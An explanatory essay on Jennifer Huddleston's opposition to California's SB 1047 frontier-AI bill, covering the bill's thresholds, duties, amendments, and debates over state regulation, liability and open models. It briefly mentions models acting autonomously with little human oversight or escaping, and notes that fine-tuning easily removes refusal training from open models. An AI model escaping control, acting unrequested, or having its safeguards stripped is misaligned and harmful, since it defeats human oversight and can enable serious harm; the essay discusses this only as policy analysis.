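# Jennifer Huddleston's Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047

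## What would SB 1047 have required, and of which developers?

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed safety duties and liability on the developers of the largest AI models. Jennifer Huddleston, a senior fellow in technology policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, studies how regulation by government agencies affects new technologies. She opposed the bill in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

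Huddleston's training is legal rather than technical. The Cato Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston* page lists a law degree from the University of Alabama and a political science degree from Wellesley College. It also lists expert testimony before Congress and state legislatures on AI, antitrust, online speech and data privacy. Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was legal too. It concerned the bill's wording, which changed a good deal between February and August 2024.

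### Which models the bill covered

The bill's full name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), put its main duties on developers of "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created another covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

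The bill defined the cost of training as the average market price of the cloud computing at the start of training, as reasonably assessed by the developer. Salaries and data did not count, and the market price applied even to companies that ran their own chips for less.

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency adopted no regulation, the original thresholds stayed in force. The agency could not change the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by 2027. In that case, the agency could cover fewer models by raising the compute thresholds, but in practice it could not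 cover more by lowering them, because the dollar thresholds would still exclude cheaper models.

Prices were already near that point in 2024. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older rented chips. Few if any developers had passed the threshold yet. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (June 2024), described the bill's targets as models so advanced "that they are not yet known to exist".

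### What a developer had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol would have set out the protections the developer would use, how it would test the model, when it would shut the model down and how it could change the protocol. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer would also have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request. It would have needed cybersecurity adequate to protect the model from theft, including by sophisticated attackers.

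Testing came next. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records that would let third parties repeat the tests. Critical harm meant one of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
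- the same scale of damage from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count as critical harm. The bill's strictest provision barred a developer from releasing a model or using it commercially if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

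The developer would also have had to be capable of a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training, the model and all derivatives (copies and modified versions) that the developer controlled. This limit mattered most for open models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and modify. The final version of the bill would not have required developers to shut down copies that others had downloaded, which nobody can recall.

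From 1 January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. These incidents included theft or escape of the model's parameters, a critical failure of controls, and autonomous behavior that no user had requested, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

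The whistleblower rules barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who reported violations, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm, to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The rules also protected contractors and unpaid safety advisers, and applied to warnings about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. Developers had to offer an anonymous internal channel for complaints. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut those customers' models down.

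### Reasonable care, lawsuits and penalties

SB 1047 would have required a developer to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that its model was safe. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin called reasonable care the most common standard in existing tort liability. Calvin was counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsoring organizations. A court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of rivals with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill made these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a good protocol would have been strong evidence for the defense but would not by itself have protected the developer from liability.

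Only the attorney general could have enforced SB 1047, except that a worker could seek a court order against retaliation. The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for an injunction, but could seek civil penalties against a developer only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, and occurred in 2026 or later. This threshold was well below that of a critical harm. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages. The bill left existing negligence law in place and did not apply where federal law preempted it.

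### Four developers

A startup that spent $2 million fine-tuning an open covered model would have had no obligations under the bill, because fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million did not make a company a developer. It is a little less clear who would have been responsible for the modified model. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for small fine-tunes, and the legislature probably meant that. But the final definition of a derivative includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so on a literal reading the startup's model is neither a covered model nor a derivative.

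A second firm fine-tunes the same model with 4 × 10^25 operations for $12 million. This exceeds both fine-tuning thresholds, so the result is a new covered model. The firm takes over responsibility for it from the original developer and must meet the full list of duties.

A lab that trains a model from scratch with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a market cost of $80 million, would not be covered. Its training uses twice the compute threshold but doesn't meet the cost condition. A lab that does the same training for $150 million would be covered. Its first penalty could reach $15 million, and a later one $45 million.

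Two labs that do the same amount of computing may well build equally capable models, even if one pays less for it. Because the bill's coverage depended partly on the cost of training, a run that it would have covered one year could fall outside it a few years later as computing gets cheaper.

### How the text changed

Critics who wrote in different months were often attacking different bills. Four versions matter most.

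| Text of 2024 | New models covered | Standard for the developer | Compliance papers | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Exclude hazardous capabilities, or take on the full duties | To a new Frontier Model Division, with perjury clause | For any violation |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Reasonable assurance | Same | For any violation |
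| 3 July | Same | Reasonable assurance | Same | For any violation from 2026 |
| 19 August | Same | Reasonable care | To the attorney general, no perjury clause | Only for harm or imminent risk, from 2026 |

Wiener's original bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost condition. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that one could reasonably expect to perform about as well on common benchmarks. As training methods improve, developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of performance, so the second test would have covered smaller and cheaper models over time. Early complaints that the bill would reach small developers therefore had a basis in its text.

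A developer could exempt a weaker model by making a "positive safety determination", certifying under penalty of perjury that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. This would have been fairly easy for a model that was plainly less capable than others already known to be harmless. The version the Senate passed on 21 May kept the exemption under a new name and also kept the similar-performance test.

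Wiener's amendments of 5 June, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), removed the similar-performance test and added the $100 million floor. *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article in MultiState's policy newsletter, attributed the change to industry fears that the bill would eventually cover smaller models. Supporters of regulation disliked the change, and Mowshowitz complained that a law which had grown stricter over time would now grow weaker.

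To address concerns about open models, the same amendments clarified that the shutdown duty did not cover freely licensed copies held by others. They also shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model using more than 25 percent of its original training compute. Previously, the original developer could have remained responsible for a heavily modified version of its model.

Later in June the Assembly's privacy committee replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations, removed the exemption for weaker models and added audits, to start in 2028. The text of 3 July, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), still set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. It also kept the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would review developers' certifications and issue guidance.

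The largest revision came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 15 August and appeared in print on 19 August. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with many of the changes. Calvin's summary lists the main ones. The revision eliminated the Frontier Model Division and gave its most important tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under an enlarged board. Dean Ball, a persistent critic of the bill, objected in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the division survived "in all but name". Signed statements to the attorney general replaced certifications under penalty of perjury. The standard for developers changed from reasonable assurance to reasonable care, and civil penalties now depended on actual harm or imminent risk. A developer would answer only for harms that its own conduct had caused or materially enabled. Fine-tuners gained their permanent $10 million floor.

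Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. They moved audits up from 2028 to 2026 and required developers to publish their protocols, which earlier drafts had only required them to send to the state. Even so, objections to criminal liability or a new regulatory agency apply far more to the July text than to the version that reached Newsom.

Support for the bill narrowed as it became milder. The Senate passed the May version by 32 to 1, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). On 28 August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16, with 15 members not voting. Ghaffary (2024) reported the count that day as 41 to 9, probably because some members added their votes after the first tally. On 29 August the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9.

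## Why did Huddleston oppose the bill?

The best evidence of Huddleston's reasons is a comment she submitted in 2025, a year after the veto. The US Justice Department and the National Economic Council, a White House office, had asked the public which state laws were seriously harming the national economy or interstate trade. In *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, Huddleston (2025) replied that state regulation of AI and data privacy raises costs and disrupts markets, especially for smaller companies. She objects mainly to regulation by states. Because AI services cross state lines, she thinks Congress should regulate AI if it needs regulation at all.

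Huddleston mentioned SB 1047 once in those comments, in a note to a sentence listing California, New York and Texas as states that had considered AI laws. Huddleston did not discuss the compute threshold, the developer's liability, the testing and shutdown duties or the effect on open models. No statement under Huddleston's name addressing those provisions has surfaced from before the veto, so Huddleston's view of them in 2024 is unclear.

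Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'*, an article in a libertarian magazine, made a fuller case against California's approach during the 2024 debate. Its authorship is unconfirmed, and its resemblance to the 2025 comments is not enough to attribute its arguments to Huddleston, because other free-market critics made very similar ones. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in September 2024 that SB 1047 would help squeeze American developers between regulators in Brussels and Sacramento, in the institute's *Eurocrats plot to hobble US AI leadership on our own shores*. Thierer has also used the phrase "Sacramento Effect" at a hearing, according to the institute's *European Union AI regulation is both model and warning for U.S. lawmakers*.

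It is also hard to tell which version of the bill Reason magazine was criticizing. The article mentions only "a new California bill" and doesn't name SB 1047 or Wiener, though its references to foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) make SB 1047 the obvious candidate. It describes Colorado's AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, as recent and treats the California bill as pending, which fits the Senate's May text and every later one. It doesn't mention thresholds, liability, particular safety duties or open models, so its contents don't show which of these versions it was criticizing.

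### How a California rule reaches other states

The argument in Reason starts from the Sacramento Effect, the claim that California's rules become national rules in practice because companies cannot easily comply in one state alone. *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* (Josephson, 2024) traces the idea to the political scientist David Vogel, who wrote about car emissions in 1995. Congress let California set stricter standards in 1970 and raised the national standards to California's level in 1990. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's newer rules.

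In that case other governments copied California. But a rule can also spread even if no other government acts, when companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product. This is why people far from California see labels warning of chemicals "known to the State of California" to cause cancer.

Reason's main precedent was California's 2018 privacy law. It protects California residents even when the activity takes place outside the state, which pushes companies with customers across the country toward broader compliance. Supporters of the law agree that it had this effect, including Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which favors stronger privacy rules. In *Californians Deserve Better than Newsom's 'DOGE but Better'*, Geoghegan (2025) wrote that California had in effect set privacy standards for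 users across the country.

A rule about AI training might not spread in the same way. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, Josephson lists five conditions for this: a large market, a government able to enforce its rules, the political will for strict rules, a target that cannot escape by moving, and a product that is expensive to split into separate versions. Before SB 1047 existed, Josephson estimated that a California rule on personal data in training sets had about an 80 percent chance of spreading nationally, and that a rule based on the amount of computing used in training had about a 20 percent chance.

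Josephson gave two main reasons for the low figure. One was that the public seemed to have little desire to regulate large models, though the legislature's votes for SB 1047 weaken that claim. The other was that a developer could save a copy of the model partway through training and offer that less-trained version where the rule applied. This would have been an unattractive way around SB 1047, because the developer would have had to sell Californians a weaker product than its rivals did.

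Some of the bill's duties also applied before training began, such as writing a safety protocol and protecting the training run from theft. A developer cannot limit these to the copies that it will later sell in California. The state could also regulate many developers directly, because it hosts most of the world's leading AI companies, as Bertuzzi and Miller (2026) note in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'*. For SB 1047, 20 percent therefore looks too low.

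These points partly support Reason's comparison with self-driving cars. A robotaxi company can avoid a state's rules by not driving there, but according to the article, the development of foundation models "cannot, in most cases, simply be removed from a state". This argument is fairly convincing for duties on training, since one training run produces the model that everyone uses. It is less convincing for duties on release, because a company can refuse to serve customers in one state, although refusing California would be expensive.

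### Who should decide

A state law is not objectionable just because it has national reach. Josephson hoped that people who wanted AI regulation would use California's influence. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 1047 as "first-in-the-nation safeguards" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. The case for California going first was that nobody else had acted. Brookings noted in *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation?* (2024) that Congress had held hearings and considered many bills without passing any. On this argument, a California law would be worthwhile if it was better than nothing, even if it did not fully substitute for a federal one.

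Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, told a House subcommittee that the usual defense of state experiments, that states are "laboratories" whose mistakes stay local, fails when one or two large states in effect set the rules for everyone. A voter in Ohio has no say over the California legislature. Huddleston similarly holds that states may decide how their own agencies and police use AI, but that rules affecting interstate activity should come from Congress or from regulators to whom Congress has given clear authority.

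This principle is reasonable, but it does not address the point about inaction. If Congress passes nothing for years, the practical choice is between a state rule and no rule. Huddleston would rather hold back state laws while Congress debates. Whether that is wise depends on how dangerous the models may become during that time, and neither the 2025 comments nor the Reason article discusses the disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

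The line between a state's own affairs and the national market is also not very firm. State purchasing is one of the areas Huddleston would leave to the states. In the spring of 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that touched on how California approves its AI suppliers. Policy specialists cited in Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) said the order might have little legal force but would still shape company policies, because the companies want the state's business.

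Reason also raised a constitutional limit on state laws, known as the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Thierer says a state law may be unconstitutional if its costs to interstate commerce substantially outweigh its benefits within the state. Reason argued only that some of California's technology laws were open to such a challenge, and that they act as national policy until a court intervenes.

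Opponents could have challenged SB 1047 under the dormant commerce clause, but the challenge would have been difficult. The bill did not favor California companies over out-of-state companies, so opponents would have had to show that it placed an excessive burden on interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge of that kind to a California law on pork, most of which came from farms in other states. The clause was therefore weak evidence that the state had exceeded its powers.

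### One standard or many

Huddleston emphasizes the patchwork of differing state laws that a national company must obey all at once. Her example is again data privacy, on which more than 19 states had passed broad laws by 2025. She describes a small business that must comply with several of these laws just to run a website, because they apply according to where its visitors live. Compliance costs such a business tens of thousands of dollars. The comments cite a projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that the cost to the whole economy will exceed $1 trillion by 2032. They also cite California's estimate that companies might spend $55 billion on initial compliance with its privacy law.

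These figures are a poor guide to what SB 1047 would have cost. The privacy estimates total the costs to a very large number of ordinary businesses that hold customer data. SB 1047 would have put its main duties on a handful of very large developers at most, so even a high cost for each would have totaled a tiny fraction of $55 billion.

The patchwork argument is also in tension with the Sacramento Effect, because if every developer followed California's rules everywhere, the country would have one standard, perhaps a bad one, instead of many conflicting ones. Both can happen to some extent. On privacy, companies spread California's practices nationwide, and other states still passed their own laws. Reason treated a patchwork as the "best-case scenario" and a costly California regime as the likelier result. Huddleston relies mostly on the patchwork argument and warns that a patchwork could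 deter "potentially lifesaving applications" of AI.

By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. So Huddleston was right to expect more than one state to act. But all three states chose transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which looks rather like the spread of car emissions rules. Three similar laws cost much less to follow than three conflicting ones, so the burden depends on how far their details differ.

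Similar reasoning applies to the supposed squeeze between California and the European Union. A developer that already tests and documents its models for European regulators can reuse much of that work in California if the rules overlap. The squeeze is worst where the rules conflict, and Reason gave no example of a conflict between European law and the California bill. Its specific examples were state proposals to ban self-checkout in shops and AI in government call centers, and a plan by California's privacy agency to regulate automated decisions. Those complaints may be fair, but they are not reasons to reject SB 1047.

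### Compliance costs and small firms

Reason concluded that compliance would cost so much that only the largest companies could develop AI, and that they would spend money on compliance that could have improved their products. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Jeremy Howard, an AI entrepreneur, thought SB 1047 itself would concentrate power in a few large corporations because only they could afford to obey it. Huddleston argues generally that a patchwork of AI laws would raise costs for small businesses, but she doesn't apply this argument to the California bill.

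The strength of this argument depends heavily on the version of the bill. The similar-performance test gave small developers some reason to worry until 5 June, when a minimum training cost of $100 million replaced it. A company that can spend that much on one training run is not small, and a company spending less could have kept developing AI without any of the main duties. The claim that only the largest firms could develop AI is therefore wrong, as stated, for the June text and all later versions.

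Until August, the bill had no separate $10 million floor for startups that fine-tuned someone else's large model. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Wiener cited this floor as evidence that the bill had taken open-model developers' concerns into account.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, rejected the idea of a choice between regulation and innovation. In *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, Gandhi (2024) called the claim that the bill would harm innovation a talking point of the largest companies. Meta's opposition to the bill is some evidence against the theory that it would have protected those companies, but a rule can hurt Meta and hurt its smaller rivals more. The industry was also divided. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, an analysis of an early version, lists "a host of tech companies"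 among the supporters.

A narrower version of the argument holds even with the $100 million floor. Much of the compliance work, such as writing a protocol and hiring an auditor, costs about the same whether a model is just over the threshold or far above it. If that work cost $5 million, to use an illustrative figure, it would add 5 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but only half a percent to a $1 billion run. The burden would be proportionally heavier for a newer lab trying to catch up with the leaders, which might keep a model just below the threshold to avoid it. This would have been a real disadvantage, but a small one compared with the $100 million the lab already needed for training.

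Reason did not mention that the bill would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener's office said would give startups and researchers low-cost access to computing power.

The bill could still have indirectly harmed startups that build on other companies' models. Fei-Fei Li, a co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and the technology industry group NetChoice raised this among their objections. NetChoice's *Flicking the Kill Switch on California's AI Leadership* complained that the bill demanded extensive safety protocols "based on hypothetical risks". Higher prices would probably have been the smallest harm, since a large developer can spread the cost of testing and audits over many customers. A startup would have lost more if the developer delayed a model, limited what customers could do with it, or decided that releasing it was not worth the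 legal risk. The $100 million floor would not have protected startups from these decisions, because the large developer would have made them.

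## How did other critics argue about thresholds, liability and open models?

Huddleston's known objections concern which government should regulate AI, while the best-known critics of 2024 attacked the bill's provisions. Most of them wrote before the revision of 19 August, so some of their complaints are about rules that the legislature later removed.

### The compute threshold

Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, called the threshold arbitrary. Li also complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes, and that it would cover universities if they ever got enough funding to train large models. The point about universities is weak. Li described the bill as covering models that used a certain amount of computing power *or* cost $100 million, but since 5 June the bill had covered only new models that exceeded both limits. A university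 that spent over $100 million on one training run would be building a model much like a leading company's, with similar risks.

Li was right that nothing special happens to a model at 10^26 operations. The case for using that figure anyway is that a developer can work out how much computing a training run will need before it starts, which is when the bill's first duties applied, but can't test the model until it exists. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected in *California's Gift to Big Tech* that size or power does not make a model inherently dangerous. The bill didn't depend on the idea that it does, because crossing the threshold obliged a developer to take precautions and run tests, and the developer could still sell a model that posed no unreasonable risk.

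Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, made a better argument in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024). He pointed out that spending on training was multiplying every year. If a company spends $20 million on a model and triples its budget annually, its model will cost $180 million two years later. Models of that size may be commonplace and harmless by then, but the company would still have every duty meant for developers of frontier models. The bill partly addressed this by letting the state raise the compute threshold from 2027.

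It contained no remedy for the opposite problem, which is the one the evidence from 2026 points to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, reported that most of the Claude models his company released that year, including some frontier models, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. That total includes reinforcement learning, the stage that follows initial training on text, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

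SB 1047 would not have covered those models, however capable they were. Brooks expected the threshold to cover harmless models as developers spent more, but Kaplan's figures suggest that it would also have missed capable ones as developers learned to get more out of the same computing. Missing capable models is the worse fault in a safety law. Testing harmless models needlessly wastes money, but the bill used computing only as a stand-in for capability, so exempting capable models would defeat its purpose.

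Kaplan's figures cover one company, and "most" allows for exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, and gave 3 × 10^26 operations as a possible figure for one of them. Even a model that large might not have been covered, because the bill also required a training cost above $100 million. At Jack Clark's 2024 estimate of $70 million per 10^26 operations, the run would have cost $210 million. If the price had fallen to $33 million, the run would have cost $99 million and the bill would not have covered it. If the cost had stayed just above $100 million, Anthropic would have needed a protocol and an auditor for that model but could have released its other models without assessing them.

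*A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 article in the journalist-run newsletter Understanding AI, anticipated this. Labs were already releasing mid-sized models that beat the largest models of the previous generation. If that continued, the article suggested, labs might never want to spend $100 million on a frontier model, and the bill would have little effect.

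The original bill's similar-performance test guarded against this. Weil (2024) praised the test for that reason in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, shortly before Wiener removed it. The test would probably have covered the Claude models that Kaplan described, but it would also have brought about something close to what Brooks feared. Over time, a fixed compute threshold exempts increasingly capable models and a fixed performance threshold covers more developers, so somebody has to keep revising either one. SB 1047 let the state revise its threshold in only one useful direction.

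The same argument returned in autumn 2026 over a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, with a cut-off of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. His estimate is compatible with Kaplan's figures only if he meant the industry's very largest models. If so, Brooks was right that some training budgets would keep growing, but it doesn't follow that the models they paid for are harmless.

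No argument by Huddleston about the compute threshold has surfaced.

### Liability for misuse

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, thought the bill was flawed regardless of where it set its thresholds. Ng (2024), in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, argued that it regulated AI technology when it should have regulated applications. He would have welcomed a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, standard watermarks for generated content, and more money for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

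Understanding AI illustrated a similar worry with trucks, which can be turned into bombs by filling them with fertilizer and diesel fuel. If manufacturers had to certify that nobody would use their trucks this way, they might have to stop making them, which would hurt everyone who uses trucks for other purposes.

Ng's principle works well for deepfakes, where the law can punish the person who makes them. It works less well for the harms in SB 1047. Attacking a power grid is already a crime, but the threat of prison does little to stop someone who expects to escape or doesn't care, and no defendant can compensate the victims of a mass killing. The developer is better placed to act early, because it can test the model before anyone misuses it and train it to refuse. A truck manufacturer has no similar way to stop its trucks from carrying fertilizer. And if a model does the damage while acting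 with little human oversight, the law may have no user application to regulate.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and the ranking member of the House science committee, objected to holding the original developer liable when someone else misuses its model. Reason's *California's AI Bill Threatens To Derail Open-Source Innovation* quotes her statement. Li made the same objection and added that no developer can predict every use of its model.

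The final text instead asked developers to take reasonable care, and would have held them liable only for harm that their own conduct caused or materially enabled. Suppose two companies' models each help an attacker do $600 million of damage to water systems. One company had tested for this, found a weakness and fixed it, but the attacker used a method no one had thought of. The other company skipped the tests. Under the final text, the first company would have had a strong defense and the second a weak one, whereas Lofgren's description makes it sound as though both would lose.

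Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the Wharton School, similarly equated the standard with the care people would expect of an ordinary company that knew its product could do $500 million or more in damage (Werbach, 2024, *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*).

Ng's complaint about vagueness is harder to dismiss. The draft Ng read required "appropriate" protections against misuse, and even leading researchers disagree about what those are. A developer might adopt safeguards that seem sensible today and then face a jury years later, after opinion about AI has shifted. The August revision removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, which Ng thought made this problem worse, but developers could still face a jury. Brooks, writing on 23 August, still expected developers to learn what "reasonable" meant only at trial.

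That uncertainty is a real drawback, but a more precise law would have drawbacks too, because safety methods change quickly and a detailed list of required precautions could be out of date within a year or two. Developers also face much of this uncertainty without any new law, since a person harmed by a product can already sue for negligence and ask a jury what a reasonable company would have done. SB 1047 would have added penalties of up to 30 percent of the cost of the computing.

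Gabriel Weil, a law professor, made the opposite criticism, that the bill's liability was too narrow, in a commentary on its spring text that the Institute for Law and AI republished. He objected that the state would have to prove that a developer had fallen short of its duties, which is very difficult when nobody has yet thought of the precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful, so both companies in the water example would pay.

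American courts already treat a few activities this way, such as blasting and crop dusting. Under a two-part test that Weil cites from the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, the activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations clearly meets the second condition. The first is harder to establish, but Weil argues that if a system could plausibly cause over $500 million in damage, and nobody knows how to make such systems safe, care alone doesn't remove the risk.

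Even strict liability is limited by what the company can pay. If a firm worth $5 billion builds a model that might do $100 billion of damage, the last $95 billion doesn't affect its decisions. Weil therefore wanted compulsory insurance, which would also give an insurer a say in risky releases. He also wanted punitive damages for smaller accidents, scaled to the catastrophe that might have happened, and civil penalties based on the risk a model posed rather than the cost of training it.

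Weil replied to the objection that strict liability would stifle innovation by arguing that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable to build. This is fairly convincing for a company that charges its users, but it fails for one that gives its model away. An open model might bring its users $1 billion in benefits and carry a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is only $5 million, so society would gain a great deal from the release. But the developer would bear the $5 million and collect little of the $1 billion, so it might well decide not to release the model.

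Lofgren and Weil made contradictory claims about how far the bill's liability went, and Weil was closer to right. The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" strengthened his complaint and weakened Lofgren's. Huddleston is not known to have made an argument about developer liability under SB 1047 or about regulating applications instead of models.

### Open models

Lofgren also predicted that developers would respond by no longer releasing open models. The Reason article on open-source innovation makes this its main argument. Its authorship is unconfirmed, so its arguments can't be attributed to Huddleston. It describes the July text, with the perjury clause and audits from 2028, but never mentions the $100 million floor, so a reader could easily conclude that the bill applied to anyone who published a model.

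Understanding AI used Meta to explain more carefully how the bill might have stopped a release. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, then the most powerful open model. SB 1047 would not have applied to it, because training its largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold. Meta's next generation of models might have exceeded the threshold.

Suppose the bill covered a new Meta model, and Meta trained it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks before publishing its parameters. Anyone could then fine-tune a copy, and research has shown that fine-tuning easily removes such refusals. This would cost far less than $10 million, so responsibility for the altered copy would probably stay with Meta. Brooks and Zvi Mowshowitz, who took opposite sides on the bill, both read it that way.

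Before releasing a model, Meta would have had to consider the cheap modifications that strangers might make to it, as well as the model itself. If those modified copies posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, Meta could not have released the model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but Meta can do none of this once people have downloaded the files. The bill set the same standard for both companies, but it was much harder to meet for an open model.

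The law could have prevented a release without forbidding it. If one plausible reading of a statute exposes a company to large penalties, its lawyers will usually advise it to avoid the risk, and Meta had less to lose by withholding a model because it was giving its models away.

Startups would have quickly felt the loss of new open models, because many build on them and can't afford to train their own. They would have had to pay for access to a closed model on its owner's terms or use an older open one. Understanding AI expected the market to split, with the better models closed and the open ones much weaker. Reason quotes a group of academic researchers from the University of California and over 20 other institutions who also expected fewer open releases, which would harm their research.

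That argument was good, but some critics also made a bad one. Li wrote that a "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models that might be deleted. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had explained in June, before Li's article, that the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers "themselves control". Wiener pointed to the same limit, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

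According to the committee's summary, the bill's shutdown duty covered only derivatives that the developer controlled, but the duty to take reasonable safeguards against derivatives causing critical harm had no such limit. The ban on release also covered the risk from derivatives. Meta would therefore not have had to shut down copies of its model that others controlled, but it would have had to consider what those copies could do before releasing the model.

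Brooks also criticized the duty to make a model's actions traceable to it, comparing this to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. The comparison overstates the duty, which in the committee's summary applied only "to the extent reasonably possible". A developer can do little to trace the actions of a model running on a stranger's computer, so the duty would require little in that case.

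Werbach dismissed the claim that the bill would hurt small firms, because the $100 million and $10 million thresholds excluded them, a fact many opponents ignored. He was more concerned about the effect on open models. He agreed with Meta that open models spread power more widely and let more people work on safety, and he doubted that banning them would keep them from bad actors. He still concluded that the amended bill treated them reasonably, because Meta would be responsible for its own model but not for versions that others ran. That description is accurate for the shutdown duty but too generous for the bill as a whole, as the committee's text shows, and startups that depend on open models could still have suffered.

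Other supporters accepted that the bill might stop some releases and thought it should. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Mowshowitz told Understanding AI. Weil agreed that developers should restrict access to a model if they can't rule out that it would cause enormous damage in the wrong hands. He also thought it made little sense to spend public money competing with China while giving China the most powerful American models.

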